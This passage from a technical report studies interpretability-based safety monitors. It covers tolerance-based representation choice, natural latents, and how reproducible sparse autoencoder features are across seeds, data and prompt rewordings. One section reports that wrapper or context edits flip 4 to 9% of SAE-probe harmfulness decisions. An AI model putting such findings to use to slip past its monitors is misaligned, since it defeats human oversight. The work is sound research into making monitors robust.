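The problem becomes harder when a representation also has to predict its own future, because merging two states then changes what every other state has to predict. The macrostates and the Markov chain of clustered states in the section on bottlenecks both have this requirement.

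*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013; first presented in 1997) studies this problem for an agent that moves between states and receives rewards. Each action has some chance of leading to each next state. Two states can share a block if their rewards differ by at most ε and if, for every action, their chances of moving into each block differ by at most ε. The algorithm starts with a coarse partition based on rewards and splits any block that violates the second condition, until none does.

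When ε is zero, the algorithm finds the unique smallest partition regardless of the order of the splits, but when ε is positive, it has to choose how to split some blocks. In the paper's example, a block consists of three groups of states, and the middle group is close enough to join either of the others. Either choice can be better, depending on the splits it forces elsewhere, and the program picks one arbitrarily.

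As a result, the algorithm may not find the smallest partition, and raising the tolerance can produce more blocks instead of fewer. An increase in the block count as tolerance rises is therefore not necessarily a sign of a bug. However, Dean and colleagues prove that the result never has more blocks than the exact minimal partition. They also prove that deciding whether a partition with at most a given number of blocks exists is NP-complete, even when the smallest partition is of manageable size. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem of this kind in polynomial time.

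### Conflicts that no pair reveals

With more than two possible actions, checking pairs of cases may not be enough. Li and Shen give an example with three cases and the loss of each strategy:

| | Ask for clarification | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Case 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of these cases can share a cell because one strategy is best for both: asking for cases 1 and 2, assisting for 1 and 3, and refusing for 2 and 3. No strategy is best for all three, so if they all share a cell, the controller can do no better than choose among the strategies at random with equal chances, which gives an expected loss of 1/3 in each case. A procedure that merged cases after checking only pairs would create this three-case cell. Two cells are enough to avoid any loss, and there are three ways to divide the cases between them, so the smallest representation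 is not unique even with a tolerance of zero.

The example has ties, but a tolerance can create group conflicts without them. Suppose each of three cases has a different best strategy with loss 0, and the other two strategies have loss 1. If we accept an expected excess loss of 1/2 in each case, any two cases can share a cell in which the controller tosses a coin between their best strategies. If all three shared a cell, at least one case would have an expected excess of 2/3 or more. The coarsest partition therefore has two cells, and again there are three ways to form them.

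Li and Shen call a group of cases a minimal conflict if the group can't share a cell within the tolerance but could if any one case were removed. They prove that a minimal conflict never has more cases than there are strategies. With three strategies and 96 cases, it is therefore enough to check 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. An alarm has only two actions, so pairs are enough. Pairs are also enough when the tolerance limits the spread of a single probability, because a cell meets the limit if the cases with its lowest and highest probabilities do.

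Finding the fewest cells is then a colouring problem. Each case is a point, each colour is a cell, and each minimal conflict links its members. The task is to use as few colours as possible without giving all the members of any conflict the same colour. This is ordinary graph colouring if every conflict is a pair, and hypergraph colouring if some conflicts have three or more members. The problem is NP-hard in general when the number of strategies can grow.

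For a problem of moderate size, Li and Shen start with a few known conflicts instead of listing them all. They find the fewest colours that satisfy these conflicts and check each resulting cell against the tolerance. If a cell fails, they extract a minimal conflict from it, add it to the list and colour again. At every step, the number of colours is a lower bound on the number of cells needed, so the first colouring whose cells all pass has the fewest cells possible.

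Checking every new cell for conflicts matters when repairing an existing representation. Suppose three cases need three different strategies, and the current cells are {1,2} and {3}. A search within these cells finds only the conflict between 1 and 2. Separating those two and then merging either one with 3 to keep the total at two cells would create a new conflict.

Li and Shen ran this calculation on the 96 held-out SmolLM2 cases, using the human ratings. Here the tolerance limits the excess loss in each case, and the controller can choose at random.

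| Allowed excess in each case | Fewest outputs |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.30 and 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 1 |

A single output is enough once the allowed excess reaches 0.3695. Three outputs are always enough because the code can name the best strategy, which is the uninformative answer from the section on labels, so approximation offers no benefit at tolerances up to 0.20. The two SAE features have four possible values, more than the three outputs required, yet they lost 0.1166 even when the controller could also read the policy. This is because the loss depends on which cases share a cell, which the number of cells alone doesn't reliably show.

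The transitions between three, two and one outputs are uncertain because noise in the ratings affects these counts as well as the information gap. There is also little evidence that conflicts among three cases occur in practice. Li and Shen built their three-case example by hand. They searched for a similar conflict in natural language and found a candidate, but it disappeared when they tested it again with new responses.

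They also identify a condition under which allowing a small tolerance doesn't change the exact answer. Suppose every case has a unique best strategy, and the second-best is always at least ρ worse. For any tolerance below ρ/2, two cases can share a cell only if they have the same best strategy, so the coarsest representation is again unique. In the five-value example, the five cells stay unique as long as the allowed spread is below 0.08, the smallest difference between any two chances. The condition is little help with a continuous risk score, which usually has no smallest difference between values.

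### Average and worst-case tolerances

Most of the tolerances in earlier sections limit the average excess loss, but the output counts limit the excess in each case, which can be very different. Suppose the controller should assist in 99% of the cases in a cell and refuse in the other 1%, and a wrong choice always has an excess loss of 1. Always assisting gives an average excess of 0.01. To minimize the largest expected excess in any case, the controller has to toss a coin, which gives an expected excess of 0.5 in every case.

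Li and Shen prove that for any cell

β · W ≤ V ≤ W

where V is the lowest possible average excess, W is the lowest possible worst-case excess, and β is the share of the rarest case. In the example, β is 0.01, so the bounds are 0.005 and 0.5. Every partition that meets a worst-case tolerance also meets the same tolerance on average. An average tolerance therefore allows at least as many partitions, and often more, and this leaves more room for equally good answers.

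They also show that W is the largest average excess that any mix of the cell's cases could produce. A representation chosen with a worst-case tolerance therefore stays within that tolerance when the mix of prompts changes, as long as the losses in each case stay the same and no new kinds of case appear. This requires more cells and good estimates of the losses in every case, including the rare ones.

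### Interchangeable features

Selecting features from a fixed vocabulary can give several answers even when sufficiency is exact. A set of features is a Markov boundary of the label if the other features add no information about the label once the set is known, and no smaller subset has this property. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) studies data in which the label has more than one Markov boundary. The boundary is unique if every combination of feature values can occur. Redundant features break this condition, because a feature and its exact copy never take different values.

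In the three-feature version of the running example, all eight combinations occur, so the only boundary consists of asking for instructions, naming a victim and asking how to avoid detection. If the dictionary contained five copies of each feature, there would be 125 boundaries. They would all have the same cells, so choosing a different one would change only the names.

Features can also be interchangeable without being copies. Suppose only the harmfulness of a request affects the label. One feature's strength reveals the request's harmfulness and length, and another's reveals its harmfulness and formality. Each feature is a Markov boundary on its own, but their cells differ. The coarsest representation would record only harmfulness, but no feature in the vocabulary does that.

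With a tolerance, near-copies of a feature also become interchangeable. The features for instructions and for naming a victim together have an excess loss of 0.0023 nats. Replacing the victim feature with one that disagrees with it at random in 5% of cases raises the excess to 0.0039 nats, so both pairs qualify under a tolerance of 0.004. If each of 20 selected features has one adequate substitute, there are about a million equally acceptable lists, so retraining or resampling can change the selected features even when nothing has gone wrong.

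Statnikov and colleagues search for the alternatives with a loop. They find one boundary, delete some of its members from the data, search again among the remaining features, and keep the new set if it predicts the label as well as the first. A shorter version can test whether a particular feature is necessary. We delete the feature from the dictionary and select the best set from what remains. If the excess loss stays within the tolerance, the feature is replaceable. The concept behind the feature may still be necessary, because the replacement may be a near-copy. To test the concept, we have to delete every feature related to it and search again.

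### What good representations have in common

Although the cells can differ, the forecasts can't differ by much. Let p_A be the chance of an unsafe output given the full activations, and let p_T and p_S be the forecasts from two representations whose log loss is within ε nats of the best possible. As the section on measurement showed, Pinsker's inequality gives

E[(p_T − p_A)²] ≤ ε/2

and the same holds for S. Each forecast is therefore within √(ε/2) of p_A in root mean square. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two forecasts is at most the sum of their distances from p_A:

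√E[(p_T − p_S)²] ≤ √(ε/2) + √(ε/2) = √(2ε)

The bound also applies to the forecasts of trained probes, as long as ε measures their excess over the true optimum and not over the best probe found so far. The excess can come from an information, accessibility or fitting gap.

For the first and last groupings of the five values, the larger excess is 0.0042 nats, so the bound is 9.2 percentage points, while the actual difference is 6.7. Because of the square root, forecasts converge slowly as the tolerance shrinks. A tolerance of 0.01 nats allows a difference of 14 points, and 0.0001 nats still allows 1.4. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point requires a tolerance of 0.00005 nats, and verifying an excess that small takes about 160,000 held-out cases by the rule from the same section.

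Root mean square is also an average, so the forecasts can differ by more than that on some prompts. They differ by more than d on at most a 2ε/d² share of prompts. With ε = 0.001, the forecasts could be more than ten percentage points apart on up to a fifth of prompts.

Small differences can still change decisions near a threshold. If the alarm threshold is 0.25, the cell with a true chance of 0.26 triggers the alarm under the first grouping, where its forecast is 0.30, but not under the last, where its forecast is 0.22. The two groupings lead to different decisions in a fifth of all cases. But if a miss counts as a loss of 3 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, not sounding the alarm adds only 0.04 to the expected loss in each of those cases, because the true chance is so close to the threshold.

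Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that plan ahead. They let two states share a cell only if, for every action, the best achievable future reward differs by at most ε, but they don't require all such states to share one. Many groupings satisfy this condition. For any of them, an agent that plans with the merged states loses at most

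2ε/(1 − γ)²

of its total reward, where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 200ε out of a possible total of 10. The guarantee doesn't depend on which grouping the agent uses, but it becomes weak quickly as the agent plans further ahead.

Some distinctions are also common to every good representation. Suppose two patterns have weights w₁ and w₂ and chances p₁ and p₂. If they share a cell, both get the same forecast, and Pinsker's inequality implies an excess log loss of at least

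2 · [w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)] · (p₁ − p₂)²

If merging two cells loses more than ε, every ε-sufficient representation must separate them. In the five-value example, where each weight is 1/5, merging two cells whose chances are at least 0.16 apart loses at least 0.0051 nats. With a tolerance of 0.005, every qualifying grouping therefore separates the same six of the ten pairs. The other four are neighbouring pairs, and a qualifying grouping can merge or separate any one of them. An auditor can safely report the six separations, but whether a neighbouring pair is merged depends on which qualifying grouping was chosen.

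With real activations, a single pattern has almost no weight, but the bound also applies to groups of prompts. If a representation's values have the same distribution in two groups, it loses at least the amount given by the formula, with the groups' shares as weights and their average chances in place of p₁ and p₂. Suppose 5% of prompts are disguised harmful requests with an average chance of 0.30, and the rest have an average of 0.02. A representation that ignores this difference loses at least 0.0074 nats, so every representation that loses at most 0.005 nats must distinguish the two groups to some extent.

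### Natural latents

Another response is to change the definition so that approximate solutions are nearly unique. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study two people who model the same data with different hidden variables, and give conditions under which each variable nearly determines the other. For data in two parts, X₁ and X₂, a variable Λ has to satisfy two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ accounts for almost everything the parts have in common:

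I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

The second is redundancy. In its stronger form, it means that either part alone is nearly enough to recover Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ δ and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ δ

If Λ satisfies the first condition and Λ′ the second, then Λ nearly determines Λ′. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ)

The last term is at most δ, because X₁ alone nearly determines Λ′. The other term is at most I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(X₁; Λ′ | X₂, Λ), which is at most ε + δ, because X₂ also nearly determines Λ′. Therefore

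H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ

If both variables satisfy both conditions, the bound holds in each direction, so the variables are the same up to relabelling and a small error. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee this.

We can compare this with sufficiency by taking the activations as one part and the label as the other. Mediation is then I(A;Y|T) ≤ ε, which is exactly ε-sufficiency. Redundancy also requires the label alone to nearly determine the representation, which is a severe restriction. In the five-value example, knowing the label still leaves 1.57 nats of uncertainty about which cell a pattern is in. For a yes-or-no label, the only variables that the label fully determines are a constant and the label itself. The method therefore works when the activations already nearly determine the label, because otherwise a copy of the label can't be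 recovered from them.

A more useful choice is two views of the model's internal state, such as activations at two layers or two tokens. Suppose both views show whether a request asks for instructions. The first also shows whether it names a victim, and the second whether it asks how to avoid detection. Either view determines the instructions feature, so δ is zero. Given that feature, the other two features have only 0.014 nats of mutual information in the running example, so ε is 0.014. The instructions feature is therefore an approximate natural latent. One could recover it from any other variable that meets the conditions equally well, with an error rate of at most about 1%.

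This uniqueness comes with worse prediction. The instructions feature alone has an excess log loss of 0.0105 nats, almost a third of the information available about the label, because redundancy excludes anything that only one view contains. A harmful sentence that affects the activations at a single token would be excluded for the same reason. Mediation can also make the variable finer than the label requires. If the prompt's language can be determined from either view alone, the variable has to record it, even if it has no bearing on safety.

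There may also be no natural latent. If most requests that name a victim also ask how to avoid detection, the instructions feature no longer accounts for everything the views share, but neither view predicts the other's extra feature reliably enough for the latent to include it.

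## Measuring stability across seeds, samples and wordings

We can measure how much a representation depends on the run that produced it by building it several times and comparing the features, the space they span or the predictions made from them. Two runs can agree closely on one of these and hardly at all on another, so a single "stability" figure can be misleading.

### Matching the features of two runs

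SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run is usually unrelated to feature 12 in another. To compare two dictionaries, we compute the cosine similarity between every feature direction in one and every direction in the other. We can then pair each feature with its nearest neighbour, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Most studies count a pair as the same feature if its similarity is at least 0.7.

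The 0.7 threshold is far above chance. The best match for a given feature among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But two features with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, so matched features can differ a good deal.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this test. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately and called a feature shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both similarities reached 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features, shared 42%. The Pythia SAEs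 were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more runs were added. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these orphan features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature's assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the feature.

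Cosine matching can miss real agreement. If one run has a single feature where another has three perpendicular ones that it combines equally, each similarity is 0.58 and nothing matches. Cosine similarity also gives every direction in activation space the same importance, although activations vary much more along some than along others. For two linear probes with weights w_A and w_B, the correlation between their scores is

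corr = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine similarity of the weights is −0.8, yet the scores have a correlation of 0.83, because the probes disagree only about the coordinate that hardly varies.

### The chance that a feature comes back

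A comparison of two runs gives one percentage for the whole dictionary. To find out which features are reliable, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a reappearance probability for each one:

p̂_i = (number of other runs with a match for feature i) / N

The experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features and k = 64 active features per token. Each feature was compared with those in the other 95 runs (N = 95), and it counted as reappearing in a run if its decoder similarity with any feature there was at least 0.7. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

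When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features, the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions became much worse. Switching off four times as many unstable features did little damage. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), but switching off four times as many more than made up for that difference. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

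Unstable features may still be needed to predict a safety label. The tests measured average effects on ordinary text, and a feature that fires on one token in 550 could still be the only one that responds to a particular disguise. Applying the deletion test from the previous section to all the unstable features at once would show whether the prediction depends on them.

Training 96 SAEs is rarely practical. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether a single run is enough to predict which features are stable. They first trained SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds at each of three values of k, the number of features the SAE may use at once. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of features were stable at k = 64,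 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of features never fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Activations in this model have 512 coordinates, so an SAE that may use 256 features at once is hardly sparse, which probably leaves many equally good dictionaries.

Lim and colleagues then trained a classifier on six statistics from one run, such as how often a feature fires and how much reconstruction worsens without it. At k = 64, the classifier separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.816. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because nearby directions could replace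 them.

The classifier is useful for screening. It reached an AUROC of 0.846 on a larger Pythia model, against 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it reached 0.772, but only after rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's ranges; without that step it did worse than guessing. The AUROC leaves out features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

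A feature's chance of reappearing is hard to estimate from a few runs. If the feature has a match in two out of two other runs, its true chance of reappearing could still be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. Matches in four out of four runs raise this lower limit to 47%, and matches in 95 out of 95 raise it to 97%.

Two features might also match in direction by coincidence and respond to different text. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing the features' activity on the same tokens. At k = 64 and 128, matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This check is worth running whenever a claim is about what a feature detects.

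### The same space with different features

A feature can also fail to reappear because the other run describes the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose run A has three perpendicular features with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, and run B has three others with strengths

b₁ = (2a₁ + 2a₂ − a₃)/3

b₂ = (2a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃)/3

b₃ = (−a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃)/3

The directions in run B are also perpendicular and have length 1. Every similarity between a feature in A and one in B is either 0.67 or −0.33, so none reaches 0.7 and the feature overlap is zero. Now suppose that the log-odds of an unsafe output are −2 + 3a₁. The same number in terms of run B's features is −2 + 2b₁ + 2b₂ − b₃, so the two runs give identical forecasts:

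| Prompt | Strengths in run A | Strengths in run B | Log-odds | Chance of an unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 1.33 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.67, 0.67, 1.67 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.67, 1.67, 0.67 | 4 | 0.98 |

A team using run A would report that predicting the label takes one feature, while a team using run B would report that it takes three. If the second team could keep only one feature, its predictions would no longer agree with the first team's. If the strengths are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between b₁ and a₁ is only 0.67. A stability test that fixes the number of features in advance can therefore make the predictions look less reproducible than they are.

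The overlap is also sensitive to the threshold. In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 raises the overlap from 0% to 100%, because each of the three features in run A then matches a different feature in run B.

To compare the spaces, let X_B be the matrix whose columns are run B's feature directions, and let P_A be the projection onto the space that run A's features span. The overlap is

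overlap(A→B) = ‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖²

For directions of length 1, this is the average squared cosine of the angle between each feature in B and run A's space. In the example, it is 1 for the full sets of features. For the selected features, it depends on the direction of the comparison. Run A's one feature lies within the space spanned by run B's three features, so the overlap of A with B is 1. Run A's feature captures only a third of run B's space, so the overlap of B with A is 1/3. A report should include both numbers.

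Gerasimov and colleagues used this measure on the unstable features in their GPT-2 dictionaries. The main directions of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as that other run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions worked nearly as well on another run, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. So although the individual features change from run to run, they mostly come from the same regions.

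They reproduced this in an artificial dataset where they knew the true features. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one shared plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time. The other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, although every run recovered a similar plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this shows only one way instability can arise, and that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

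Subspace overlap also has a weakness, because large subspaces overlap whatever they contain. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures a fraction r/d of a typical direction. The unstable features in GPT-2 have an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500 directions, compared with about 0.80 for stable features. The unstable features therefore occupy a smaller region, but a random subspace of 500 dimensions would still score 0.65, so an overlap of 0.70 would be weak evidence of stability. The measure is much more convincing for a selected set of 20 features, because the chance level is then below 0.03.

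### Agreement of predictions

For a monitor, the most important kind of stability is that two runs give the same forecasts on the same held-out prompts. The root-mean-square difference between forecasts measures disagreement for a risk score, and the share of prompts that get different decisions measures it for an alarm.

Raw agreement is misleading when alarms are rare. Two alarms that each flag 4% of prompts agree on at least 92% of prompts, even if they never flag the same one. A better measure is the share of prompts flagged by either alarm that were flagged by both. Equal AUROCs don't establish agreement either, because two detectors can miss the same number of harmful requests but different ones.

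The √(2ε) bound on forecast differences is about 6.3 percentage points for a tolerance of 0.002 nats. If the root-mean-square difference between runs exceeds that by more than sampling error explains, at least one of the runs has missed the tolerance.

Good agreement between two runs doesn't show what their predictions are based on. Both runs can have learned the same accidental cue, such as the question marks in Alpaca prompts. Runs that agree on ordinary prompts can also disagree on a kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain.

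### Changing the data

The studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data fixed across seeds. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes features easier to match, so the results are likely upper estimates of how stable features would be with fresh text.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the data instead. They trained SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, they counted how often encoder and decoder matching chose the same partner, and how often both similarities also exceeded 0.7:

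| SAE type | Activations | Same partner | Same partner and above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Agreement on a feature's partner is weak evidence that the two features have the same meaning. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small sample responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

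By 25 to 50 million activations, the SAEs preserved the model's next-word predictions almost as well as the reference did, and the accuracy of the best single feature for a given concept was broadly similar at every budget. An SAE can therefore perform almost as well as the reference even when fewer than a third of its features clearly match. The overlap might have been lower with different starting weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same seed.

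More data doesn't guarantee eventual agreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge under conditions that include the best possible dictionary being unique, apart from the order of its features, and training getting close to it. Approximate problems often violate the uniqueness condition, as the previous section explained. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off, at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

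### Making dictionaries more reproducible

One remedy is to choose a more stable type of SAE, although it will usually reconstruct activations less accurately. Among the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, a standard ReLU SAE with about 62 active features per token explained 83% of the variance, and 81% of its features were stable. The TopK version with k = 64 explained 89%, but only 52% of its features were stable. Lowering k to 32 raised the stable share to 62% and reduced the explained variance to 86%.

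Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalised the squared weights of SAEs in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, as statisticians do to stabilise regressions. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With the penalty, the share of live features that met the strict encoder-and-decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Much of that gain comes from shrinking the dictionary. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived the penalty. The number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 (under 2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would give similar results, but they didn't test one. The surviving features also seemed to control the model's output more often. Adding a feature's direction during generation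 had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. However, 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE were left out because they had no valid description. If every trial with them had failed, the rate would be 8.0%.

Someone with enough compute for several runs can combine them instead. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and was slightly better at predicting a concept from a single feature (67.3% against 65.6%). Anyone using it to predict a safety label would still have to check the excess loss, because this procedure discards the rarest features first.

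### Why the percentages aren't comparable

The published figures range from 2% to 64% for TopK-style dictionaries alone, but they measure different things:

| Study | Model | What differs between runs | What counts as the same feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | Encoder and decoder both match in one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | Decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
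| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70m | Seed | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | Amount of data | Encoder and decoder both match in the reference run | 2–29% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70M | Seed | Encoder and decoder both match, live features only | Under 2% |

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods selected almost the same features, and Paulo and Belrose reached a similar conclusion. Requiring the encoder to match as well as the decoder can greatly reduce the number of features that match. When Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, 48% of the features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% passed when the encoder also had to match.

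The stability score also depends on the number of runs compared. A feature with a 70% chance of reappearing in any other run has a 70% chance of counting as shared if it must match in one other run, and a 49% chance if it must match in two. Under the 95% rule, it will almost never count as stable. The GPT-2 dictionaries score 52% in the table, but they would score about 75%, their mean reappearance probability, if one reported the average match with a single other run.

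Training details can have an even larger effect. Jedryszek and Crook studied the same layer of the same small model as Lim and colleagues, yet fewer than 10% of the features they found without the penalty had a decoder match above 0.7. The two studies differed in dictionary size and in several training details. Training length alone can matter a great deal. Among the features that Lim and colleagues labelled either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A percentage published for one SAE is therefore a poor guide to the stability of another.

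None of these figures measures the stability of the features selected for a safety label, either. Twenty selected features could all be stable in a dictionary where most features are not, or the reverse.

### Changing the words around a request

A representation should also remain stable when a prompt changes but the request stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with 27 public SAEs for eight language models. They changed each of 1,000 short prompts in six ways, such as putting an unrelated sentence in front, wrapping the text in a format label, adding commas or swapping a name. They then compared the active features at the last token of the original text.

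Changing the context or wrapper, for example by adding a sentence about an office window before one about jazz tickets, typically replaced nearly half of the active features. The overlap (the number of features active both times divided by the number active either time) was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for punctuation and single-word edits. Some of this change in features is expected because attention brings information from the surrounding text into each token. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the inserted text in Pythia, the response to context shrank to less than a tenth of its size.

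To find features that move consistently, they measured how each feature's strength changed and kept those that responded in at least four out of five versions of an edit, with at least 80% of the responses in the same direction. From these they took the 20 with the largest average change. On new versions of the edits, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of large movers. For all six kinds of edit, the features mostly lost activity. Different kinds of edit moved partly different features, so a list of "fragile" features for one kind doesn't carry over to the others.

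Mei and Ma then measured the effect on two frozen safety classifiers, which were linear probes trained on the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to separate harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix. The probes' AUROCs were 0.941 and 0.919 on the original prompts. AUROC stayed above 0.90 with every kind of edit, but 4.2% to 9.5% of decisions changed. AUROC depends only on how prompts rank, so it can stay high even when a shift moves many scores across a fixed threshold.

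The size of the movement was a poor guide to the damage. For Llama, adding a competing task moved the selected features more than twice as much as adding punctuation. Yet the average loss of safety margin, the distance by which a score is on the correct side of the threshold, was 0.49 for the competing task and 0.46 for punctuation. The reason is that a linear score changes by

Δz = Σ_f w_f · δ_f

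where w_f is the probe's weight on a feature and δ_f is the change in that feature's scaled strength. Large changes can cancel, or fall on features with no weight, and a small change on a heavily weighted feature can flip a decision. The original distance from the threshold matters as well. On its own it predicted repeated failures on new edits with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma. Subtracting the average loss of margin measured on a few trial edits raised this to 0.965, though the calculation requires knowing the true label.

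The 20 features selected for consistent movement accounted for 43% of the total contribution to the score change in Gemma and 56% in Llama. Ranking features by weight times change raised this to more than 90%. An auditor who wants to know why a probe is sensitive to wording should therefore rank features by that product, since ranking by weight alone can pick features that did not move.

In the same study, the conclusions stayed stable even though the selected features changed. When Mei and Ma repeated the analysis with a slightly different selection rule, the selected features overlapped with the original ones by only 0.70, but the pattern of responses across SAEs and edits had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the original.

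### A protocol for testing stability

The following procedure works for SAE features and, with small changes, for probes and trained bottlenecks.

1. Fix the label, the loss and the tolerance. Set aside one test set that no run will use for training or selection, and write several rewordings of each test prompt.
2. Train at least five runs that differ only in their seed and five that differ only in their data. For an SAE, the second group needs fresh text as well as resampled labelled prompts. Keep each prompt together with its near-copies when resampling, so that copies don't end up in both the training and the validation data.
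3. Repeat the whole selection in every run, including the choice of layer and the number of features. Refitting a probe on features chosen once tests only the probe.
4. Check that each run meets the tolerance, then compare every pair of runs. Report feature overlap, subspace overlap and prediction agreement separately.
5. Run every representation on the reworded prompts and count the changed decisions, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

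For feature overlap, the report should give the matching rule, the number of runs, whether dead features count, and results for two or three thresholds. The correlation between matched features' activity on the same text shows whether they detect the same thing. Subspace overlap should be reported in both directions, alongside the chance level r/d. For predictions, the report should give each run's excess loss as well as the differences between runs, because two poor monitors can agree perfectly.

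The two groups of runs in step 2 help locate the source of any instability. If the selected features change with the seed but not with the data, the dictionary is probably the cause, and pooling several runs may help. If they change mainly with the labelled prompts, either the selection has too little data or several features are close substitutes, and more labelled prompts would help more than another SAE. Someone using a public SAE usually can't retrain it, but can still resample the labelled prompts and repeat the selection with another public SAE for the same layer.

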